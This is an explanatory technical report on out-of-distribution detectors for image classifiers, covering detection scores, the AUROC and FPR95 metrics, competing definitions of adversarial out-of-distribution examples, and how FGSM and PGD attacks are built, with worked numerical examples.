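# PGD and one-pixel attacks as tests of out-of-distribution detectors for image classifiers

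## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. An image classifier trained on photographs of animals will return the name of an animal even for a photograph of a house number, and its output may not show that anything is wrong. A detector is meant to flag such images so that the surrounding software can reject them or pass them to a person. Researchers test detectors on natural outliers, which are unaltered images from outside the training distribution. They also test them on images deliberately altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes every pixel slightly, or by a one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel by any amount.

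### From pixels to a label

CIFAR-10, the dataset behind many of these experiments, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, from airplane to truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes them through a series of layers. The last layer but one outputs a list of numbers called features, written f(x) for an image x. ResNet-18, a network common in this field, has 512 of them. The final layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit. For class c it multiplies the features by learned weights $w_c$ and adds a learned bias $b_c$. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

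$$z_c(x) = w_c^{\top} f(x) + b_c, \qquad p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's label is the class with the largest $p_c$.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. The probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, which leaves no room for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) calls this the closed-set nature of deep networks. The highest probability can be high even when the image belongs to none of the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise and assigned its top digit a probability of 91% on average.

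### Scores and thresholds

The same experiments showed that although outliers often get a high top probability, in-distribution images (those of the kind the classifier was trained on) tend to get a higher one. A detector can use this gap to catch some outliers. In general, a detector consists of a score S, which assigns a number to every image, and a threshold τ. It accepts an image x as in-distribution if S(x) ≥ τ and flags it otherwise. In this report, a higher score means "more like the training data". Some works flip the sign, including the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), where a high score marks an outlier.

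Developers usually pick τ so that about 95% of in-distribution images pass, which means the detector wrongly flags about one in twenty of them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that choosing τ this way requires no outliers. This is useful because nobody can list in advance what inputs a deployed classifier will receive.

A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained classifier, without retraining it. Four such scores come up again and again.

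**Maximum softmax probability** is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. The score is simply the probability of the winning class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c p_c(x)$$

**Energy**, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, works on the logits before the softmax. The name comes from the free energy of physics, and the score is its negative. With the usual temperature setting of 1 it is

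$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c(x)}$$

The energy score is 2.41 for the logits 2, 1 and 0, and 12.41 for 12, 11 and 10. The softmax probabilities are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single pair of images, presumably chosen to make the point. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. However, *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes tend to get larger logits whether or not the image offers stronger evidence, and it subtracts an average offset for each class before computing the energy.

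**Mahalanobis distance** goes back a step further, to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, first compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class over the training images. They then compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features spread around those means. The score is minus the squared distance to the closest class mean, with each direction rescaled by its spread:

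$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The score depends heavily on the rescaling. Suppose the features vary independently and an image is 3 units from the nearest mean. The image loses 1 point if the training features have a standard deviation of 3 in that direction, but 36 points if the standard deviation is 0.5. Lee and colleagues' full detector also adds a small amount of calculated noise to the image and combines the scores from several layers. With 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, these additions raised the share of house-number images flagged from 54.5% to 96.4%. Two studies that both report "Mahalanobis" may therefore have run rather different detectors.

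**Nearest-neighbour distance** drops the assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, which Sun and colleagues tested on real features and rejected. They divide each feature vector by its length, giving $\hat f(x)$, and measure the distance to the k-th closest training image:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert \hat f(x) - \hat f_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The detector uses k = 50 on CIFAR-10. It has to store the features of all 50,000 training images, though search software keeps the lookup fast.

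All four scores depend on the image only through f(x), so two images with the same features would get the same four scores, however different they looked.

### Near and far outliers

The difficulty of detection depends heavily on the outliers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a shared benchmark and code library, divide them into near outliers, which differ from the training images in what they show, and far outliers, which also differ in general appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain small photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles. CIFAR-100 comes from the same image collection as CIFAR-10, so the two differ in little besides their subjects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, list the far sets as MNIST (handwritten digits in greyscale), SVHN (house numbers photographed from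 the street), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the training classes.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same near and far groups. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), post-hoc detectors now handle far outliers very well but do worse on near ones.

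OpenOOD is a benchmark of natural shifts. Its ImageNet version has an optional setting with blurred, restyled or otherwise degraded photographs. A blurry photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution in this setting because it still shows a dog. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that the benchmark leaves out images that someone has altered to cause an error. A good OpenOOD result therefore doesn't show how well a detector handles such images.

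### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise how well a score separates in-distribution images from outliers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution image scores above a random outlier. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better.

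Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten images:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five in-distribution images | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Five natural outliers | 0.92, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 |

The five in-distribution images and five outliers form 25 pairs. The in-distribution images at 0.99 and 0.95 score higher than all five outliers, those at 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. The in-distribution image therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the in-distribution images, which means all five in a set this small, so τ = 0.60. Two of the five outliers, at 0.92 and 0.70, are above this threshold, so FPR95 is 0.40.

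FPR95 is sensitive to a few low-scoring in-distribution images. If the lowest-scoring in-distribution image had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, AUROC would have fallen to 0.76, but FPR95 would have doubled to 0.80. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues compared energy with maximum softmax probability on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with images of house numbers as the outliers, energy had a slightly worse AUROC (0.910 against 0.919) but a much better FPR95 (0.356 against 0.485).

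If the in-distribution images stay the same but the five outliers score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.85, the in-distribution images score higher in only 8 of the 25 comparisons. AUROC is then 0.32, and every outlier passes the threshold. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than random scoring and means that the detector tends to rate the outliers as more typical than the in-distribution images. Reversing the score would raise AUROC to 0.68, but this would require knowing in advance that these outliers were coming, and it would make the detector perform badly on the outliers in the table.

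Low values of this kind also occur on unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.463 for a multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-100's near outliers. RankFeat, another post-hoc detector, scored 0.382 on the far outliers of a 200-class ImageNet benchmark.

FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ on which group the detector is meant to find. OpenOOD v1.5 treats the outliers as that group, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. For the ten scores in the table, this version gives 0.60 instead of 0.40. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer for comparing studies.

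Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs for the four scores, on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, give a baseline for unaltered images:

| Score | Computed from | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | probabilities | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Energy | logits | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | features | 0.906 | 0.930 |

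These figures date from 2023, but the set-up is still in use. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) runs the same four scores on a frozen CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with nearly the same test sets. The ranking of the scores is less stable. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance fell to 0.711 on near outliers, behind the baseline, maximum softmax probability, at 0.760. Near outliers are also not always harder to detect than far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, maximum softmax probability reached 0.803 on near outliers and 0.778 on far ones. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the two groups by how hard their images were to detect, so the near sets there are harder more or less by definition.

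### The size of a change, and what an attacker knows

Tests with altered images must limit the alteration, because otherwise an attacker could replace the whole picture. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget, ε, and state it in a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed, whatever the size of each change.

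Consider a greyscale image of four pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

| Image | Pixel values | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | – | – |
| Every pixel slightly lighter | 0.23, 0.53, 0.73, 0.93 | 0.03 | 4 |
| One pixel turned white | 1.00, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |

The change to each image is small in one norm and large in the other. A typical L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files usually store 256 brightness levels, so this budget lets the attack move each value by up to eight levels. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 even if all three of its colour values change. They also caution that no such norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

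The other condition to state is how much access the attacker has to the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it lighter would raise or lower a given score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. These may include numerical scores or only the final decision, which is more restrictive. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the learned weights. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. White-box access is a strong assumption, made mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

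## Which altered images count as adversarial out-of-distribution examples?

Researchers use the term "adversarial out-of-distribution example" for images made in different ways. In *TriScore*'s tests, it means ImageNet photographs altered to fool an ImageNet classifier. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) use it for an image from outside the training distribution that has been altered to make the detector accept it. They also define the reverse attack, which makes a detector reject an in-distribution image.

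### Three constructions

In each case the attacker searches for a change δ to the image x that stays within the perturbation budget ε, but the attacks optimise different quantities:

| Construction | Starting image | What the attack does | Correct answer for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-fooling image | In-distribution image | maximises the classifier's loss, $-\log p_y(x+\delta)$ | Disputed |
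| Attacked outlier | Natural outlier | maximises the detector score, $S(x+\delta)$ | Flag |
| Attacked inlier | In-distribution image | minimises the detector score, $S(x+\delta)$ | Accept |

Here y is the image's true class and $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to it. The loss is 0.02 when $p_y$ is 0.98 and 4.6 when $p_y$ is 0.01, so maximising the loss lowers the probability of the true class.

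*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the two attacks on the detector with stop signs and mailboxes. A car's classifier might have a class for stop signs but none for mailboxes, and its detector might use the maximum softmax probability with a threshold of 0.60 (all the numbers in this example are invented). If an unaltered photograph of a stop sign gets a probability of 0.98 for "stop", the detector accepts it and the car stops.

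An attacker who wants to fool the classifier might lower the probability of "stop" to 0.01 and raise that of "speed limit" to 0.97. The detector then accepts the image with a score of 0.97, and the car drives on. An attacker who targets the detector would instead spread the probability over many classes. "Stop" may still be the most likely class, at 0.40, but the detector now flags the image, and the car fails to act on a sign that its classifier read correctly.

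An attacked outlier must start from an image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes, such as the mailbox. The classifier gives the unaltered image a score of no more than 0.35 for any class, and the detector flags it. After the attack, the classifier gives it 0.95 for "stop", and the car brakes.

The mailbox is a straightforward case because none of the classifier's labels fits it. The stop sign at 0.40 is also straightforward because the classifier still labels it correctly. The disputed case is the stop sign that the classifier mislabels as a speed limit.

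### Does a small change take an image out of the distribution?

Chen and colleagues think that an in-distribution image does not become an outlier when it is altered without changing its meaning. They define a robust detector in terms of Ω(x), the set of changes to x that preserve its meaning. If δ belongs to Ω(x), then x + δ has the same true label as x. They assume that in-distribution images and outliers have no labels in common, and infer that x and x + δ are either both in-distribution or both outliers. For example, an in-distribution image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after imperceptible noise is added, so a detector is right to accept it, however the classifier labels it.

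The rule has the advantage of covering both in-distribution images and outliers. An attacked image of a mailbox is still an outlier because it still shows a mailbox. Anyone who thinks a tiny change can move an image of a stop sign out of the distribution needs to explain why a change of the same size can't move an image of a mailbox into it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether nine detectors, including versions of their own training method, ALOE, flag images that fool a classifier. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and made the images with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. With thresholds that accept 95% of unaltered in-distribution images, the detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the PGD images on CIFAR-10, and between 0.06% and 8% on CIFAR-100. Since the same thresholds flag 5% of unaltered images, most detectors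 treated the two groups much alike. Chen and colleagues conclude that classifier-fooling images with small changes are closer to in-distribution images than to outliers.

This is weak support for the definition, because detectors would accept the PGD images whether the images were in-distribution or the detectors missed the attack. At the same budget of 1/255, Chen and colleagues attacked the detectors themselves and made ordinary ones confuse outliers with in-distribution images. They rightly don't infer that the outliers had joined the training distribution. The definition therefore has to rest on the argument from meaning alone. That argument covers only changes that preserve meaning, which is easier to assume at 1/255 than at larger budgets.

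A statistical definition of an outlier is hard to apply, even if it seems to avoid the argument about meaning. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, call an input an outlier if its probability under the training distribution is below a small threshold, while noting that other definitions exist. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so a detector has to estimate it, and an attack can corrupt the estimate. Botschen and colleagues altered synthetic outliers to give them energy scores typical of training images. The altered outliers tended to get such scores, even though they did not resemble the training images.

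### Attention maps as a criterion

Lorenz and colleagues argue that a detector meant for real-world use should catch images that fool the classifier, because they cause errors in the deployed system. They class such images as a covariate shift, a change in how images look while the classes stay the same. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) supports this classification on the grounds that adversarial examples often lie far from the training data, though it adds that the shift is artificial and typically targets one model.

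Lorenz and colleagues' formal definition keeps Chen and colleagues' Ω(x), including the clause about membership, and adds a condition. If x′ is the altered image and $A_C$ is the attention map of the classifier C, then

$$A_C(x) \neq A_C(x')$$

An attention map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed to the classifier's label. Lorenz and colleagues compute it with Grad-CAM, a standard method for networks that process images in grids. A late layer of the network has many channels, each with an activation $a_{ki}$ for channel k at position i. Grad-CAM uses gradients to work out how strongly the activations affect the output, turns these into weights $w_k$, and adds up the weighted activations at each position:

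$$r_i = \sum_k w_k\, a_{ki}$$

The values $r_i$, enlarged to the size of the image, form the heatmap. Lorenz and colleagues compare the heatmaps before and after an attack using the L2 distance (a mean squared error here) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). The L2 distance is large when the heatmaps differ pixel by pixel, and SSIM is high when they have the same overall pattern. A large L2 distance with low SSIM means the heatmaps are completely different. If both are high, the pattern is preserved but has probably moved to another part of the image. A small L2 distance with high SSIM means the attack left the heatmap almost unchanged.

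Many attacked images had clearly different heatmaps. But DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter the label, left the heatmaps very similar on every dataset and network, even though it fooled the classifiers every time. Taken literally, the definition's inequality holds for any difference between heatmaps, so harmless noise that barely alters the heatmap would also satisfy it. Requiring a minimum difference would exclude many DeepFool images that changed the classifier's label. Grad-CAM seems more useful for describing what an attack did than for deciding which images are adversarial.

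The membership clause matters more for the dispute. Lorenz and colleagues agree that classifier-fooling images are altered versions of in-distribution data and do not come from a completely different distribution. So the two teams disagree more about what a detector should do with these images than about which distribution they belong to.

### One output, two verdicts

The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of detectors. Here are Chen and colleagues' results for two of the scores they tested on PGD images, with the percentage of correct answers under each definition:

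| Training set and score | Correct if the detector should accept | Correct if the detector should flag |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability | 89.25% | 10.75% |
| CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance | 92.87% | 7.13% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability | 99.94% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis distance | 95.71% | 4.29% |

On CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability is nearly perfect under Chen and colleagues' definition and nearly useless under Lorenz and colleagues'. On both datasets, the definition also changes which of the two scores is better. An AUROC of 0.5 between unaltered images and altered ones that fool the classifier is ideal if both count as in-distribution, but a failure if the detector should flag the altered ones. Lorenz and colleagues' conclusion that 16 post-hoc detectors are inadequate against such attacks therefore depends on their definition as well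 as their measurements.

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this overlap between fields, separates two lines of research. In one, **robust OOD detection**, the attacker targets the detector, which has to pass in-distribution images to the classifier and discard outliers, whether or not someone has altered them. This covers both attacked outliers and attacked inliers, and it agrees with Chen and colleagues' rule on which images count.

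In **unified robustness**, the attacker targets the classifier, and researchers want one method to handle both images altered to fool it and unaltered outliers. Karunanayake and colleagues argue that a single mechanism is simpler to build and maintain than two. Their formal definition requires the classifier to keep its label under every change within the budget, and the detector to separate unaltered in-distribution images from outliers. But they also include methods that detect images altered to fool the classifier instead of classifying them correctly. So either reading the altered stop sign as "stop" or flagging it could count as success.

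Lorenz and colleagues place their own work under unified robustness. The division makes it clearer which attack a study is about, but neither it nor the label "covariate shift" settles whether a detector should flag an image that fools the classifier. Another survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), also lists adversarial examples under covariate shift, but describes detecting such shifts as controversial. Classifiers should usually cope with changes in appearance, and most work on out-of-distribution detection looks for new classes. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) notes that some studies count all covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, while others count them all as outliers.

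### Catching errors or finding new content

Which altered images count depends on what the detector is for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, notes that safety authorities such as the European aviation regulator EASA see a need for such monitoring. A monitor in such a system is meant to stop bad predictions from causing harm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch the classifier's errors, a task it calls out-of-model-scope detection. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) likewise proposes that a detector should accept an image if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise.

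Under this rule, a monitor should flag the attacked stop sign if the classifier labels it a speed limit, and accept it if the classifier still labels it "stop". *GIT* (2023) sorts its test images this way, whereas common set-ups keep only the attacked images that caused an error. The monitor should still flag the mailbox, because the classifier can't label it correctly.

Guérin and colleagues first criticize the usual approach because the boundary of the training distribution is vague. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, and it's unclear whether such images are outliers. They raise the same difficulty for attacks, asking whether changing random pixels counts as an adversarial attack if it produces a few extra errors.

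They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known answers to flag every image in an outlier set and accept every ordinary test image. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of outliers, nine of which they made with attacks, including PGD. Even when the outliers belonged to new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were all on ordinary test images. It did worse on covariate shifts and attacks, where it also flagged many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A safety monitor can therefore make many mistakes even if it detects outliers perfectly.

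A drawback of judging by the classifier's errors is that retraining the classifier can change which images the monitor should flag. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) still adopts this standard because it avoids the ambiguity about what is out-of-distribution.

A classifier's errors are also harder to detect on attacked images. Averly and Chao found that maximum softmax probability often beats newer scores at detecting errors on in-distribution images and on images from other domains or styles. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that it performs poorly when some images are attacked with PGD, which tends to make the wrong class very probable. On a mixture of unaltered images and PGD images with a budget of 2/255, maximum softmax probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.32, while a score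 based on the stability of the classifier's decision reached 0.87. The paper treats separating attacked images from unaltered ones as a different task, on which the two scores had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.83, respectively.

The error rule is not cautious enough for some applications. Yang and colleagues give the example of medical image classification, where developers may want a model to reject any image that departs from its training data, even one it would have classified correctly. These developers have reason to flag images altered to fool the classifier, whether or not the alteration works.

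A novelty detector, by contrast, looks for content that fits none of the training classes, often so that people can study it or the model can learn from it, according to Yang and colleagues. The altered stop sign contains nothing new, so flagging it would only waste a reviewer's time. Chen and colleagues' rule is therefore right for novelty detection. The serious mistake is to accept the altered mailbox, because the system then labels a new kind of object "stop sign" and nobody examines it.

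## How does projected gradient descent produce them?

All three constructions require a change that stays within the perturbation budget and moves some number as far as possible. An attacker cannot try every change, because even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, there would be more than $10^{1465}$ possible images. PGD usually finds an effective change in 10 to 100 steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

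### One step along the sign of the gradient

The gradient of a quantity, such as the classifier's loss, with respect to an image contains one number for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the quantity would change if that value rose slightly. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image to adjust the image and raise the loss. Computing this gradient involves working back through every layer, so the attacker needs white-box access.

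Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in a single step. If J(x) is the loss $-\log p_y(x)$, the altered image is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

The sign function turns every positive number in the gradient into 1 and every negative number into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. FGSM therefore raises or lowers almost every pixel value by the whole budget, however large or small its gradient is.

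This follows from the L-infinity budget. For a small change δ, the gradient g gives a good estimate of the new loss:

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately to between −ε and ε, so changing one pixel value by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Each term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $g_i$. Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 0.03. Changes of 0.03, −0.03 and 0.03 raise the estimated loss by 0.0186. Changes proportional to the gradient, with the largest at 0.03, would raise it by only 0.0156.

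An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less for the rest. The attack therefore makes its largest changes to the values with the steepest gradients. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this variant, which divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explain how tiny changes can have large effects. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n, although no single input changes by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, weights all 0.01 in size and ε = 8/255, the output moves by 0.96. Random noise that shifts every input up or down by the same 8/255 would typically move it by about 0.017, because most of the effects cancel.

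For a linear model, FGSM gives the most damaging change the budget allows. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used ε = 0.25, which is reasonable for MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or background and people can still read the altered digits. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same step to work on them too. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, a CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 97%.

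*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. The networks in this study divide the space of images into regions, and the output is linear within each one. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the regions were more densely packed along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is evidence against the linear explanation, but the attack can still work because a function can bend many times and still rise overall. However, the bends mean the gradient at the original image can soon become inaccurate as the image changes.

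### Many small steps

PGD takes smaller steps than FGSM and recomputes the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced its standard form and credits the multi-step version of FGSM to Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio. The attack raises the loss, so "descent" in its name refers to descent on the negative of the loss.

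To attack an image x with N steps of size α:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective J at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest value within the budget. This is the projection.
5. Clip all values to between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.
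6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack has taken N steps.
7. If time allows, restart from new random points and keep the image with the highest J.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to

$$x^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\operatorname{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(x^{(t)}))\big)\Big)$$

Projection means moving to the nearest permitted image. Under an L-infinity budget, the permitted images form a box around x, so projection just clips each pixel value separately to its allowed range.

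OpenOOD's software rescales images by default to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which alters the change in brightness that a budget of 8/255 allows. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025), which proposes a way of training more robust detectors, therefore undoes this rescaling before the attack and restores it afterwards.

Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training images. The table gives each network's accuracy, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks:

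| Training images | Unaltered test images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images labelled those images more accurately than unaltered ones, but mislabelled every PGD image. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because FGSM produces a very restricted set of images. Tested only with FGSM, the network would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

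The random start lets the attack reach different parts of the box. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and ran it until the loss levelled off. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were very similar. Some of the changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM's changes never do. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD.

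Restarts can still strengthen the attack. On an MNIST network trained on PGD images, one run of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 91.8%, and 20 restarts reduced it to 89.3%. These experiments concern the classifier's loss around in-distribution images, so they are weaker evidence about detector scores around outliers.

An attacker who can train a similar network may not need white-box access to the target. PGD images made for one ordinary CIFAR-10 network reduced the accuracy of a separately trained copy to 6.6%.

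### One pixel value over ten steps

Researchers have to choose the step size α. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, use the rule

$$\alpha = 2.5 \times \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

With ε = 8/255 and ten steps, α is 2/255, or two brightness levels. Suppose a pixel value is originally 100/255 and the random start raises it to 103/255. The next table follows its offset from the original in units of 1/255, with invented gradient signs:

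| Step | Sign of the gradient | Offset after the move | Offset after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3 |
| 1 | + | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | + | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | + | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | + | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | − | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | − | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | + | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | + | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | + | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | + | 10 | 8 |

At step 3 the offset would be 9, and the projection reduces it to 8. The gradient's sign can change later, as at step 5, because the gradient for one pixel value depends on all the others, which also change. The final value is 108/255. If the original had been 250/255, the value would have reached 255/255 at the first step, and the clip to valid values would have kept it from going higher.

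The factor of 2.5 lets a value reach either end of its permitted range wherever it starts. The range is 2ε wide, or 16 levels here, and ten steps of two levels cover 20, so a value that starts at the wrong end can cross the range in eight steps. With ten steps of 0.5/255, a value that started at its original could move by at most five of the eight levels the budget allows.

### Choosing what to maximise

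The procedure works for any J with a usable gradient, so it can produce all three constructions. For a classifier-fooling image, J is the classifier's loss. The calculation doesn't use the detector, so any effect on the detector's score is a by-product. For an attack on the detector, J can be the detector's score, with a minus sign if the attacked image is an inlier, or a quantity that rises and falls with the score.

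In the next table, K is the number of classes and $d_c^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c. PGD maximises the expression in either column:

| Detector score | J for an attacked outlier | J for an attacked inlier |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c$ |
| Energy | $\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ | $-\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ |
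| Mahalanobis distance | $-\min_c d_c^2$ | $\min_c d_c^2$ |

The softmax objectives come from Chen and colleagues, who replace the top probability with related quantities. For outliers, the objective is the negative of the entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so the objective is highest when one class has all the probability. For in-distribution images, the objective is highest when all classes are equally likely.

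When the top probability is very close to 1, it hardly responds to small changes in the logits, and rounding can make its gradient exactly zero. The substitute for in-distribution images has gradient $1/K - p_c$ with respect to the logit $z_c$, which doesn't vanish in this case. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient's components are −0.33, 0.09 and 0.24, so the attack lowers the top logit and raises the other two.

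Lower entropy does not always mean a higher top probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a lower entropy than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 (0.69 against 0.95), but also a lower top probability. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, avoid this problem by maximising the top probability itself.

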